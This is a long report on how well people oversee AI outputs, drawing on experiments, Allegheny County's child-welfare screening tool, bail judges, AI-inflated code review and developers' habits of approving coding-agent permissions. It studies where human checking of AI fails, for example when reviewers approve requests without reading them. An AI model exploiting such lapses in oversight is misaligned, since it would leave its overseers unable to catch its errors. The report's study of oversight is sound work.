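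The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better (g = 0.19). The 34 results for creative tasks were too few to rule out no gain, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. By this division, a caseworker makes a decision when checking an "investigate" mark and does a creative task when rewriting a draft letter.

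### Checking language models

Most of those experiments used older systems that predict or classify. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

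AI agents did nearly all the work for this update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The update also included only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models tested were probably well behind today's. If people add least where the AI is much better than they are, that is a reason to expect less from human checking now.

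In an early medical experiment, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed up to six written cases each. Half the doctors had access to GPT-4, a language model that has long since been superseded. According to a summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later trial of GPT-4 in which doctors did improve modestly when they received the facts of a case in stages.

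*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a further trial, which measured the effect of wrong advice on doctors who had received training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, half the doctors had access to correct ChatGPT suggestions on six cases, and the other half had access to suggestions with errors in three of the six. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The newsletter attributes the difference to AI exposure, but both groups had AI, so the trial shows the effect of wrong advice compared with correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals,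 did compare wrong advice with no advice. It reports that correct AI support helped them greatly and that incorrect support left them less accurate than they had been without any.

Experiments on office work find similar limits. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether a writing assistant's plans and drafts contained errors. They were generally less accurate on the three tasks with planted errors than on the two without. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and, mistakenly, with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off.

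### Why rare errors defeat checking

The value of a reviewer who catches about half of a system's errors depends on how many errors the system makes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 20 of which are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs. The reviewer fixes 10 errors and introduces about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 30.

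| | 20 wrong outputs | 980 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changes | 10, which become correct | about 20, which become wrong |
| Reviewer leaves alone | 10, which stay wrong | about 960, which stay correct |

The reviewer removes 10 errors and adds about 20, so the office ends up with about 30 errors instead of 20. He accepts 98% of the correct outputs, but there are 49 times as many correct outputs as incorrect ones.

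More generally, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that he spoils. Checking reduces the number of errors only if c × e is greater than f × (1 − e), which rearranges to

e > f / (c + f)

This reviewer's break-even point is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. He helps if the system is wrong more often than that and does harm if it is wrong less often. The break-even point for the experts in *EduPanel* would be 0.10/0.54, or about 19%. With 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, they would object to about 9 wrong ratings and 98 correct ones. However, those experts were only rating how far they agreed, and a mistaken objection makes an output wrong only if somebody acts on it. If an office sends objections to a second person for a fuller check, the mistaken ones take up time but need not change any correct outputs.

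Some errors also do more harm than others. In the example, checking reduces total harm if each error the reviewer removes does at least twice as much harm as each one he adds (19.6 divided by 10). That could easily be true in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is usually much worse than a needless recall. This is less clear in the benefits office, where the reviewer might be swapping a needless investigation of one applicant for a missed overpayment to another.

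Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes less common. Only about 0.4% of women in North American breast screening have breast cancer. If the same holds for a system's errors, experiments overstate how well reviewers would do at work, because researchers plant so many errors. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the 2023 mammography experiment and in 28 of 60 in the British one.

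### What a laboratory leaves out

Professionals can reasonably object that experiments take away what makes them useful. Dell'Acqua warned recruiters in the job advertisement that there was little information about each candidate, and told them in the instructions to ignore everything except mathematical ability. They could not call a former employer, and the most they could lose by choosing badly was a $20 bonus. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study thought that their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. They doubted that an AI could rate an interview, but the experiment gave them only a score, with no interview to judge for themselves.

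This seriously weakens any estimate of how much a check adds in hiring or welfare, where a reviewer can often call an applicant and get information the system lacks. The problem is less serious for mammograms, because the image used in the experiment is also most of what a radiologist would have at work.

Other features of a laboratory may make people look better at checking than they are at work. Participants know that somebody is watching them, they have no queue of cases, and errors come up often enough to keep them alert. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online task platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate what professionals gain. Most experiments are also short, while a caseworker may use the same system for years. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results do not show how working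 with AI affects people's learning or skills over time.

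## Workplace records: when staff override systems and when they follow them

An experimenter knows which outputs are wrong, but a manager usually has only a log of decisions. The easiest figure to take from that log is the override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject, but a manager can learn little from it alone. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and two reviewers each override 10. One overrides the 10 wrong outputs and leaves no errors. The other picks cases at random, so on average he corrects one wrong output and wrongly rejects nine correct ones, and the errors rise from 10 to 18. If he chooses out of prejudice instead of at random, the wrongly rejected cases will also fall mostly on one group.

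A low override rate is just as ambiguous. A reviewer who overrides one output in 100 may be doing well if the system is wrong once in 100 outputs, but is approving outputs almost automatically if it is wrong 20 times.

Staff agreement with a system doesn't show that the system influenced them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The transcripts covered 207 reports, and the county had chosen at random which teams could see a risk score. The researchers found only two instances of caseworkers changing a decision because of a high score. Teams mostly ignored middling scores. When a score differed from their own view, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance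 on old records.

Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. To learn whether overrides help, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong or what happened to the people affected.

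### Allegheny County's screening tool

The child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has unusually good records of when staff override a system and when they follow it. When someone reports a child, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. Since August 2016, the screener has then run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and passed the report and the tool's score to a supervisor, who decides whether to investigate.

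The first version of the tool contained two models, trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. Neither model predicted abuse itself. Each model gave every child in a report a score from 1 to 20, and the screen showed only the highest of these scores. A 17 could therefore mean that one child was likely to enter foster care, or that someone was likely to report her brother again.

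If a child's foster care score reached 18, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could still decline it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) puts the override rate at 21% for children with this label. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the rate works out at 34%. The two studies covered different periods and used different versions of the scores.

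### Wrong scores on real cases

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. The county recalculated the scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the ones screeners had seen with the correct ones. The accident is valuable as evidence because nobody could ethically plant false scores in real reports of child abuse.

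When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60% of cases in which the score was too low, compared with about 30% of those in which it was correct or too high. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score did not reflect.

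Staff did less well with mistaken "mandatory" flags. The county investigated 66% of all cases with the flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The lower rate may reflect partial correction, but comparing mistaken flags with similar unflagged cases is more useful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later paper by the same three researchers under the same main title, makes that comparison. Its estimates imply that a mistaken flag made the odds of an investigation about 2.4 times as high. The finding is tentative because there were only 41 mistaken flags and the result did not meet the paper's strict standard for statistical significance. With so few cases, the 57% rate could plausibly be anything from about 42% to 72%. Still, the system's design required a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, which made rejection harder, so some needless investigations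 would not be surprising.

The fault also did not affect cases at random. Among cases with the same correct score, those that the tool had underestimated had 1.7 times the odds of being investigated and, once investigated, 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families were therefore at higher risk than even the correct score would have indicated. Some of the screeners' apparent skill at spotting wrong scores was probably skill at recognising serious allegations, which they would have investigated whatever the score was.

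The screeners' corrections protected individual children but did not fix the fault, which affected scores until December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have detected it if they had been shown the model's inputs. A screener who saw "0 previous reports" listed for a family she knew well could have told the technical staff. But the researchers also see a risk that screeners would have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records.

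### What the screeners knew

Throughout this period, screeners could still hear the caller and look up the correct history. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors to find out how they used this information.

In one case, a judge had asked the agency to look into a family with a long official record, and the tool gave it a 20. The caseworker wanted to decline because the child was already in custody, which made an investigation pointless. In another, the score was only 11 after a friend reported a single mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children. The caseworker recommended an investigation because the drug allegation came together with young children, a recent report of truancy and serious dental problems, though one or two of these would not have been enough. A third caseworker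 described a family that again scored high when an anonymous caller repeated an allegation that the agency had just investigated and found to be untrue.

In each case the model scored the family's history, while the caseworker could also consider the current situation. Each caseworker could justify an override using only the file in front of her.

Staff also had theories about the tool's design, which were harder for them to check. Nine of the 13 said that it scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. A family that pays for a private therapist, for example, leaves no county record of the treatment. But according to the county's documentation, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families without benefits. One supervisor pointed out that other records that tend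 to accompany benefits could still raise a score, so staff may have been right about the overall pattern.

### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

Cheng and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone and the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They originally reported a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated under this imaginary policy, and a 9-point gap in the real decisions. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, recalculated the results:

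| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The comparison in the first two rows is not quite fair because, on these figures, the tool alone would have selected about 59% of the children for investigation, while staff selected about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same and still found a smaller racial gap when staff decided. The tool alone would have selected 66% of reports that involved a Black child and 51% of the rest, a gap of 15 points. Staff selected 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points.

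However, the gap on Fogliato and colleagues' measure was also nine points before the tool was introduced. Staff kept the tool from widening the disparity, but there is little evidence that they reduced the existing one.

How they did this is less clear. Screeners disagreed with the tool in both directions and for both groups, and Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that screeners trusted the score more for one race than for another. Some staff told Cheng and colleagues that they never considered race, but five caseworkers said they did, to account for callers who report Black families too readily. These interviews are weak evidence about causes because they took place three to five years after the decisions in question, when the county was using a newer version of the tool.

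### Judges who override risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The evidence on overrides is much less favourable here. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail decisions made in one US city from October 2016 to March 2020 (dates from NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). When overriding the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and most made overrides no better than random. Angelova and colleagues report that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

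To reach such a result, researchers must estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They can do this where cases reach judges more or less by chance, because lenient judges then release some of the same kinds of defendant that strict judges detain. The behaviour of those released helps show how similar detained defendants would have behaved.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a possible reason for the difference between judges. Weaker judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although an address is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Judges see facts that the algorithm lacks, but these improve a decision only if the judge can tell which ones matter. The study had only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people.

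The Allegheny and bail studies test different abilities. When missing records made a score too low, an Allegheny screener could find the records or respond to an alarming call. A judge who overrode a correctly calculated score had to predict the defendant's behaviour better than a working model. The studies therefore don't show that judges would miss a criminal record that belonged to someone else, or that screeners could outperform a sound model.

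Overrides can also worsen disparities. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resist risk tools, summarises research from Kentucky, where a risk tool did not lead to the increase in releases that reformers had hoped for. This was because judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and the racial gap in releases grew. Fogliato and colleagues add that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, which widened the gap further. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score.

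Designers' choices about what to show judges also affected bail decisions in Kentucky. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that these decisions changed when judges began to receive explicit recommendations, even though the underlying predictions stayed the same.

### Whether skill survives the system

Most of the staff behind Allegheny's good results knew how to work without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screeners, compared these senior workers, who had made such decisions before the tool arrived, with less experienced colleagues. The less experienced workers followed the score more closely. This fits Bainbridge's worry about the first operators' successors, but following the score more closely is not necessarily a mistake. The senior workers investigated far more families, and some of those investigations may have been needless.

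Better-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. They compared only colonoscopies performed without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

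Critics objected that other things had changed too. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. When the doctors used the software in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier rate without it. Since trials have generally found that such software raises detection, this suggests that something besides the software's absence lowered the detection rates. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp, a habit that would perhaps be easier to break than a lost skill would be to relearn.

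### Twice as much code to review

Programmers usually submit a proposed change, called a pull request, for a colleague to review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The monthly average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, and cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI.

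Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

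The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since developers would probably have reverted more changes if reviewers had been letting many more damaging ones through. But developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo it instead of writing a fix. A change that makes the code harder to maintain may cause no visible trouble for a year.

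Even for visible faults, the share of reversions combines several things. Suppose a fraction d of proposed changes contain a fault, reviewers catch and correct a fraction r of those, and developers revert a fraction v of the faulty changes that get through. The share of changes reverted is then

d × (1 − r) × v

If 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of those, and developers later revert a fifth of the rest, then 1% of all changes are reverted (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2). If AI tools improve until only 6.25% of changes are faulty, but hurried reviewers catch only 20% of those, the share reverted is still 1% (0.0625 × 0.8 × 0.2). A manager who watched only reversions would not see that human review had become much weaker. Automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people would once have caught.

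The number of problems can also grow while their share of the total stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that reversions per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests rose 1.8 times. The company therefore had more reversions to deal with, even though they made up a smaller share of pull requests. The researchers also note that their measures miss defects and outages that do not lead to a reversion or a quick fix.

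This company had generous AI budgets and an explicit target, but review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. These figures measure only how much review takes place, and a short review by the right person may be more useful than a long one by someone else.

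### Outcomes that nobody sees

Workplace records capture the real workloads and long habits that experiments leave out, but researchers cannot control which cases staff override or which outcomes anyone records. If Allegheny's screeners decline to investigate a family, nobody visits, and the county may never learn whether the child was safe. The decision also affects the outcome, because a child is less likely to enter foster care if no investigator visits.

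This makes accuracy very hard to measure. Cheng and colleagues first calculated that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and that staff were right for 46.5%. With the county's better data, the figures became 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. The evidence that screeners were right to distrust low scores looks better, but it also has a weakness because it relies on whether other employees of the same agency then offered services.

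Organisations that open their records to researchers are probably not typical, since an office where staff approve everything without reading it has little reason to do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that technical faults like Allegheny's are common but agencies rarely admit to them.

A randomised trial in another Colorado county avoided some of these problems. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children whom callers reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams could see a risk score for a random selection of families. The researchers used hospital records to measure harm because these do not depend on whether the agency investigated. Children in families whose scores teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same overall share of families in both groups.

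The score took no account of the current allegation, and the teams did not get this result by simply following it. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, which let them focus more on what had recently changed. An index of six kinds of hospital visit also fell, but the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the six.

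Grimon and Mills also estimate that staff with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to simulate this comparison, because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone for a group of families. The trial itself measured how much the tool helped experienced staff, but an organisation that relies on human oversight needs to know how much staff improve on the tool's own decisions.

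## What workers report about checking AI outputs

Researchers have to ask reviewers why they approved an AI output, because logs don't record their reasons. A reviewer who approved an output after four seconds may have thought it was safe, had thirty more waiting, or worried about what would happen if she objected. Reviewers can describe what they try to check, what gets in their way and why they stop. But they can't say how accurate their checking is, because they don't know which errors they missed, and some will describe their habits too favourably.

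### Twelve graders and 82 answers

In 2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reported on four workshops in Germany with 12 people who had graded student work in psychology or computer science. Hardly any had used AI for grading. A language model had already graded 41 answers to each of two exercises. The participants received the answers on paper and had 20 minutes to check the grades, or about 15 seconds per answer.

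Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They soon decided this was hopeless. One participant blamed the layout of the answers for bringing back old grading habits. The groups then discussed checking only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, those from students about to fail, or those that were easiest or most fun to check.

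Graders' choice of which AI grades to check affects which errors they can find. Someone who checks only full marks can only take points away, and one participant who did this felt bad about harming students. Another in the same group looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more. If every grader chose the more enjoyable task, overly generous grades would go uncorrected.

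The participants wanted to know whether their job was to find errors, fix them or answer for every grade. They also wanted to know how confident the AI was and where it tended to go wrong. When they designed their own screens, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer. One participant suggested showing the AI's grading policy instead of individual results, which would make some design errors easier to find. For example, if the policy gave no credit for a valid alternative method, correcting it would help every student who used that method.

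Several participants felt bored, tired or useless. One group also felt that a human owed it to the students to take responsibility for their grades, and some participants were willing to finish the checking in their free time. The paper interprets these reactions with a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating and manageable, gives people some control and contact with others, and lets them see how well they are doing. The graders had no such feedback, so several groups added progress bars or statistics to their designs. A 20-minute exercise cannot show how people feel after months of this work, but in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), the eight tutors complained over three months that the work was repetitive and that they could not see its results.

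### What developers read and what they skip

Software agents are language-model systems that plan a task, edit files and run commands with little help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used these agents at least weekly. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

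The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test. Others accepted the default settings. One developer used an agent that another team had set up, and did not think his own team had chosen the model.

The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its stated reasoning unprompted. Some suspected trouble only when a task took unusually long. Once the agent finished, they compared the old code with the new and ran tests. One developer read every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on his knowledge of it. Another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

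Reading everything was hard to keep up. The agents produced a lot of code, and developers found it slower to read than their own. If they asked for a correction, they had to read it all again, since the agent might have changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts, each of which can miss a different kind of error:

| What developers relied on | What it can miss |
|---|---|
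| The agent's plan | Steps where the agent departed from the plan |
| Passing test results | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| A quick look at summaries, files and function names | Small errors inside a function |
| The agent's judgement, when the technology was new to them | Errors that only a specialist would recognise |

The researchers at first disagreed about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, and settled on calling them imperfect but necessary. That description seems fair for tests, if someone has checked the tests, but it is harder to defend for unfamiliar technology. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted their answers more when they matched, though two models can make the same mistake.

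### Permission requests that become routine

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. Half were in Sweden, and the rest were in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. The researchers then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions.

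Of the 107 respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another had at first worried about permissions but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. A third interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, reported testing and releasing the code without reading any of it.

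The answers also show why self-reports need careful interpretation. Although 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said in another question that they read requests carefully, so more than a fifth claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. Some of them may have meant that they concentrate on dangerous requests, since 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

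Selective reading can be sensible. Suppose a developer receives 100 requests a day and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly. Reading them all takes 25 minutes, while reading only the 20 that would change or delete something takes five. But a request to open a password file can expose the password without changing anything, so a developer who reads only those 20 would miss it.

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. As with a low override rate, this could mean that most requests are harmless, but it is more worrying given that people report clicking without reading. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because it could treat a tired user's habit as a preference.

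Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* to find out whether people who check code carefully also check actions carefully. In August and September 2026, they surveyed 203 users of coding agents in 25 countries, nearly two-thirds of whom lived in the United States. Of these users, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure for single types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

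Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey was too small to rule out a fairly large one. A manager who knows that a programmer reads code carefully therefore has little reason to assume that the programmer checks commands as carefully. The two checks also catch different problems, since a command can delete a database without leaving a trace in the code the programmer later reviews.

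Respondents who knew about the risks did not report reviewing agents' actions more carefully. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It does not show that awareness makes people careless, because frank respondents may be more likely to report both, and some developers may rely on watching the agent instead of reading its requests.

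In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but the developers interviewed in 2025 seldom did. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspected that their participants saw little need to watch because they gave agents small, quick tasks. Longer tasks may since have given workers more reason to watch, but survey respondents could also easily overstate how much they watch by ticking a box.

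### Pressure, blame and faults that nobody reports

Lack of time comes up in almost every study. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. Half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and these people tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. One respondent thought the agent created more work than it saved, but said "we are very pressured to use it". He and colleagues studied a company that ordered its staff to double their output. At such a company, a reviewer who slows down to read may be seen as holding up work.

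Managers could easily miss the strain of supervising AI agents, because the agents reduced the workload of 83% of respondents. Yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

Workers can fear blame whether they accept an output or change it. In the same survey, 46% feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or that had stopped feeling like their own, which is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The grader who took points away worried about the opposite mistake, that the AI had been right and the student had lost marks because of the human check. A worker who expects more trouble from a wrong override than from a wrong approval has a reason to approve when in doubt.

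Workers also commonly complain about training. In a 2026 survey by the website Nurse.org, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60% of nurses with some exposure to AI at work said their employer had not trained them adequately. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 692 nurses and 2,065 physicians in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports that 41% of the nurses used AI for work and that most nurses felt unsupported in using it. These figures describe preparation for using AI in general, so they probably include many nurses with no formal duty to check it.

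Few of these surveys asked whether workers could report a recurring fault, even though developers who use an agent set up by another team cannot fix its settings themselves. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Without a record, ten people may each correct the same fault and think it was a one-off. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity.

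### What workers say they add

Workers often say they contribute knowledge that the system lacks. The union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 US nurses from January to March 2024 (Advisory Board, 2024). Half said their employer used health records to calculate how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of these nurses, 69% said their own assessments differed from the computer's. The calculation depends on nurses entering information as events happen, so a nurse at the bedside may know that a patient has got worse before the record shows it. But the survey does not establish which assessment was right when the two differed, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond because the union was campaigning on the issue.

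In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she found that it had picked out "something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not read it, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan. This is a second-hand account of one error, and nobody knows how many similar summaries were filed unread. The same participant did not want AI to replace people in decisions that need an understanding of someone's circumstances.

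The most common reason Wu and colleagues' developer respondents gave for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can recognise a misunderstood request without being better at programming than the agent, because they know what they wanted.

Workers also value duties that have little to do with finding errors. The graders wanted to add encouragement and useful comments for students. The developer who read every line felt he owed colleagues an explanation of his code. An employer that measures only corrected outputs would give no credit for either.

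People are less reliable when they describe how a system works. The Allegheny screeners believed that their tool penalised contact with public services, which was a good reason to investigate it but not enough to establish a design error.

### Oversight before a system is bought

Most of these workers first encountered the system after someone else had chosen it. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (September 2025) argue that oversight of AI in US public benefits should begin much earlier. Their report draws on a workshop with benefit recipients, advocates, government officials, and legal and technical experts. They want agencies to consult people when defining the problem, inviting bids, testing the system and monitoring its use, and to ask at every stage whether AI is suitable at all.

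If a caseworker points out before her agency buys an AI system that "overpayment recovered" is a poor target for finding fraud, the agency can ask suppliers for something else. A year later, it may have to renegotiate a contract and retrain its staff. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that caseworkers are well placed to spot problems but have little authority over wider policy. They recommend that agencies record when and why staff change an output, and use those records to improve the whole system. They also want agencies to give reviewers enough time, avoid rewarding speed, and state whether reviewers may overrule a decision completely or only adjust it within a margin.

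Recipients and their advocates can supply facts that staff don't have. When a system matches a recipient to someone else's record, the recipient knows at once that the record is wrong, while a caseworker may see only two similar names. One recipient cannot detect a difference in error rates between groups, but a legal aid office with hundreds of clients might notice a pattern worth investigating.

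Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban think consultation needs formal powers. If a body of recipients cannot approve or refuse a system, it should at least be able to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. Members should get help with technical documents and be paid in a way that does not count against their benefits. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which had no such power, could influence the model's inputs but could not prevent the pilot.

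The report comes from advocacy organisations and does not test its recommendations. It acknowledges that research offers little guidance on how human oversight should work in practice or what training reviewers need. The main argument for consulting people early is that an agency can still change its mind before it buys.

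## Trials of ways to make checking more effective

An office that has already bought its system can still change what staff see first when they check outputs, what they are asked on screen, which cases reach them and how they practise. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly in short experiments. A good remedy raises the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, without leading them to wrongly change many more right ones or using up the time the system was meant to save.

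### Judging the case before seeing the output

A caseworker who sees "investigate" before she opens the file may read it looking for reasons to agree. If she writes down her own view first, the mark cannot influence that view, and any disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think.

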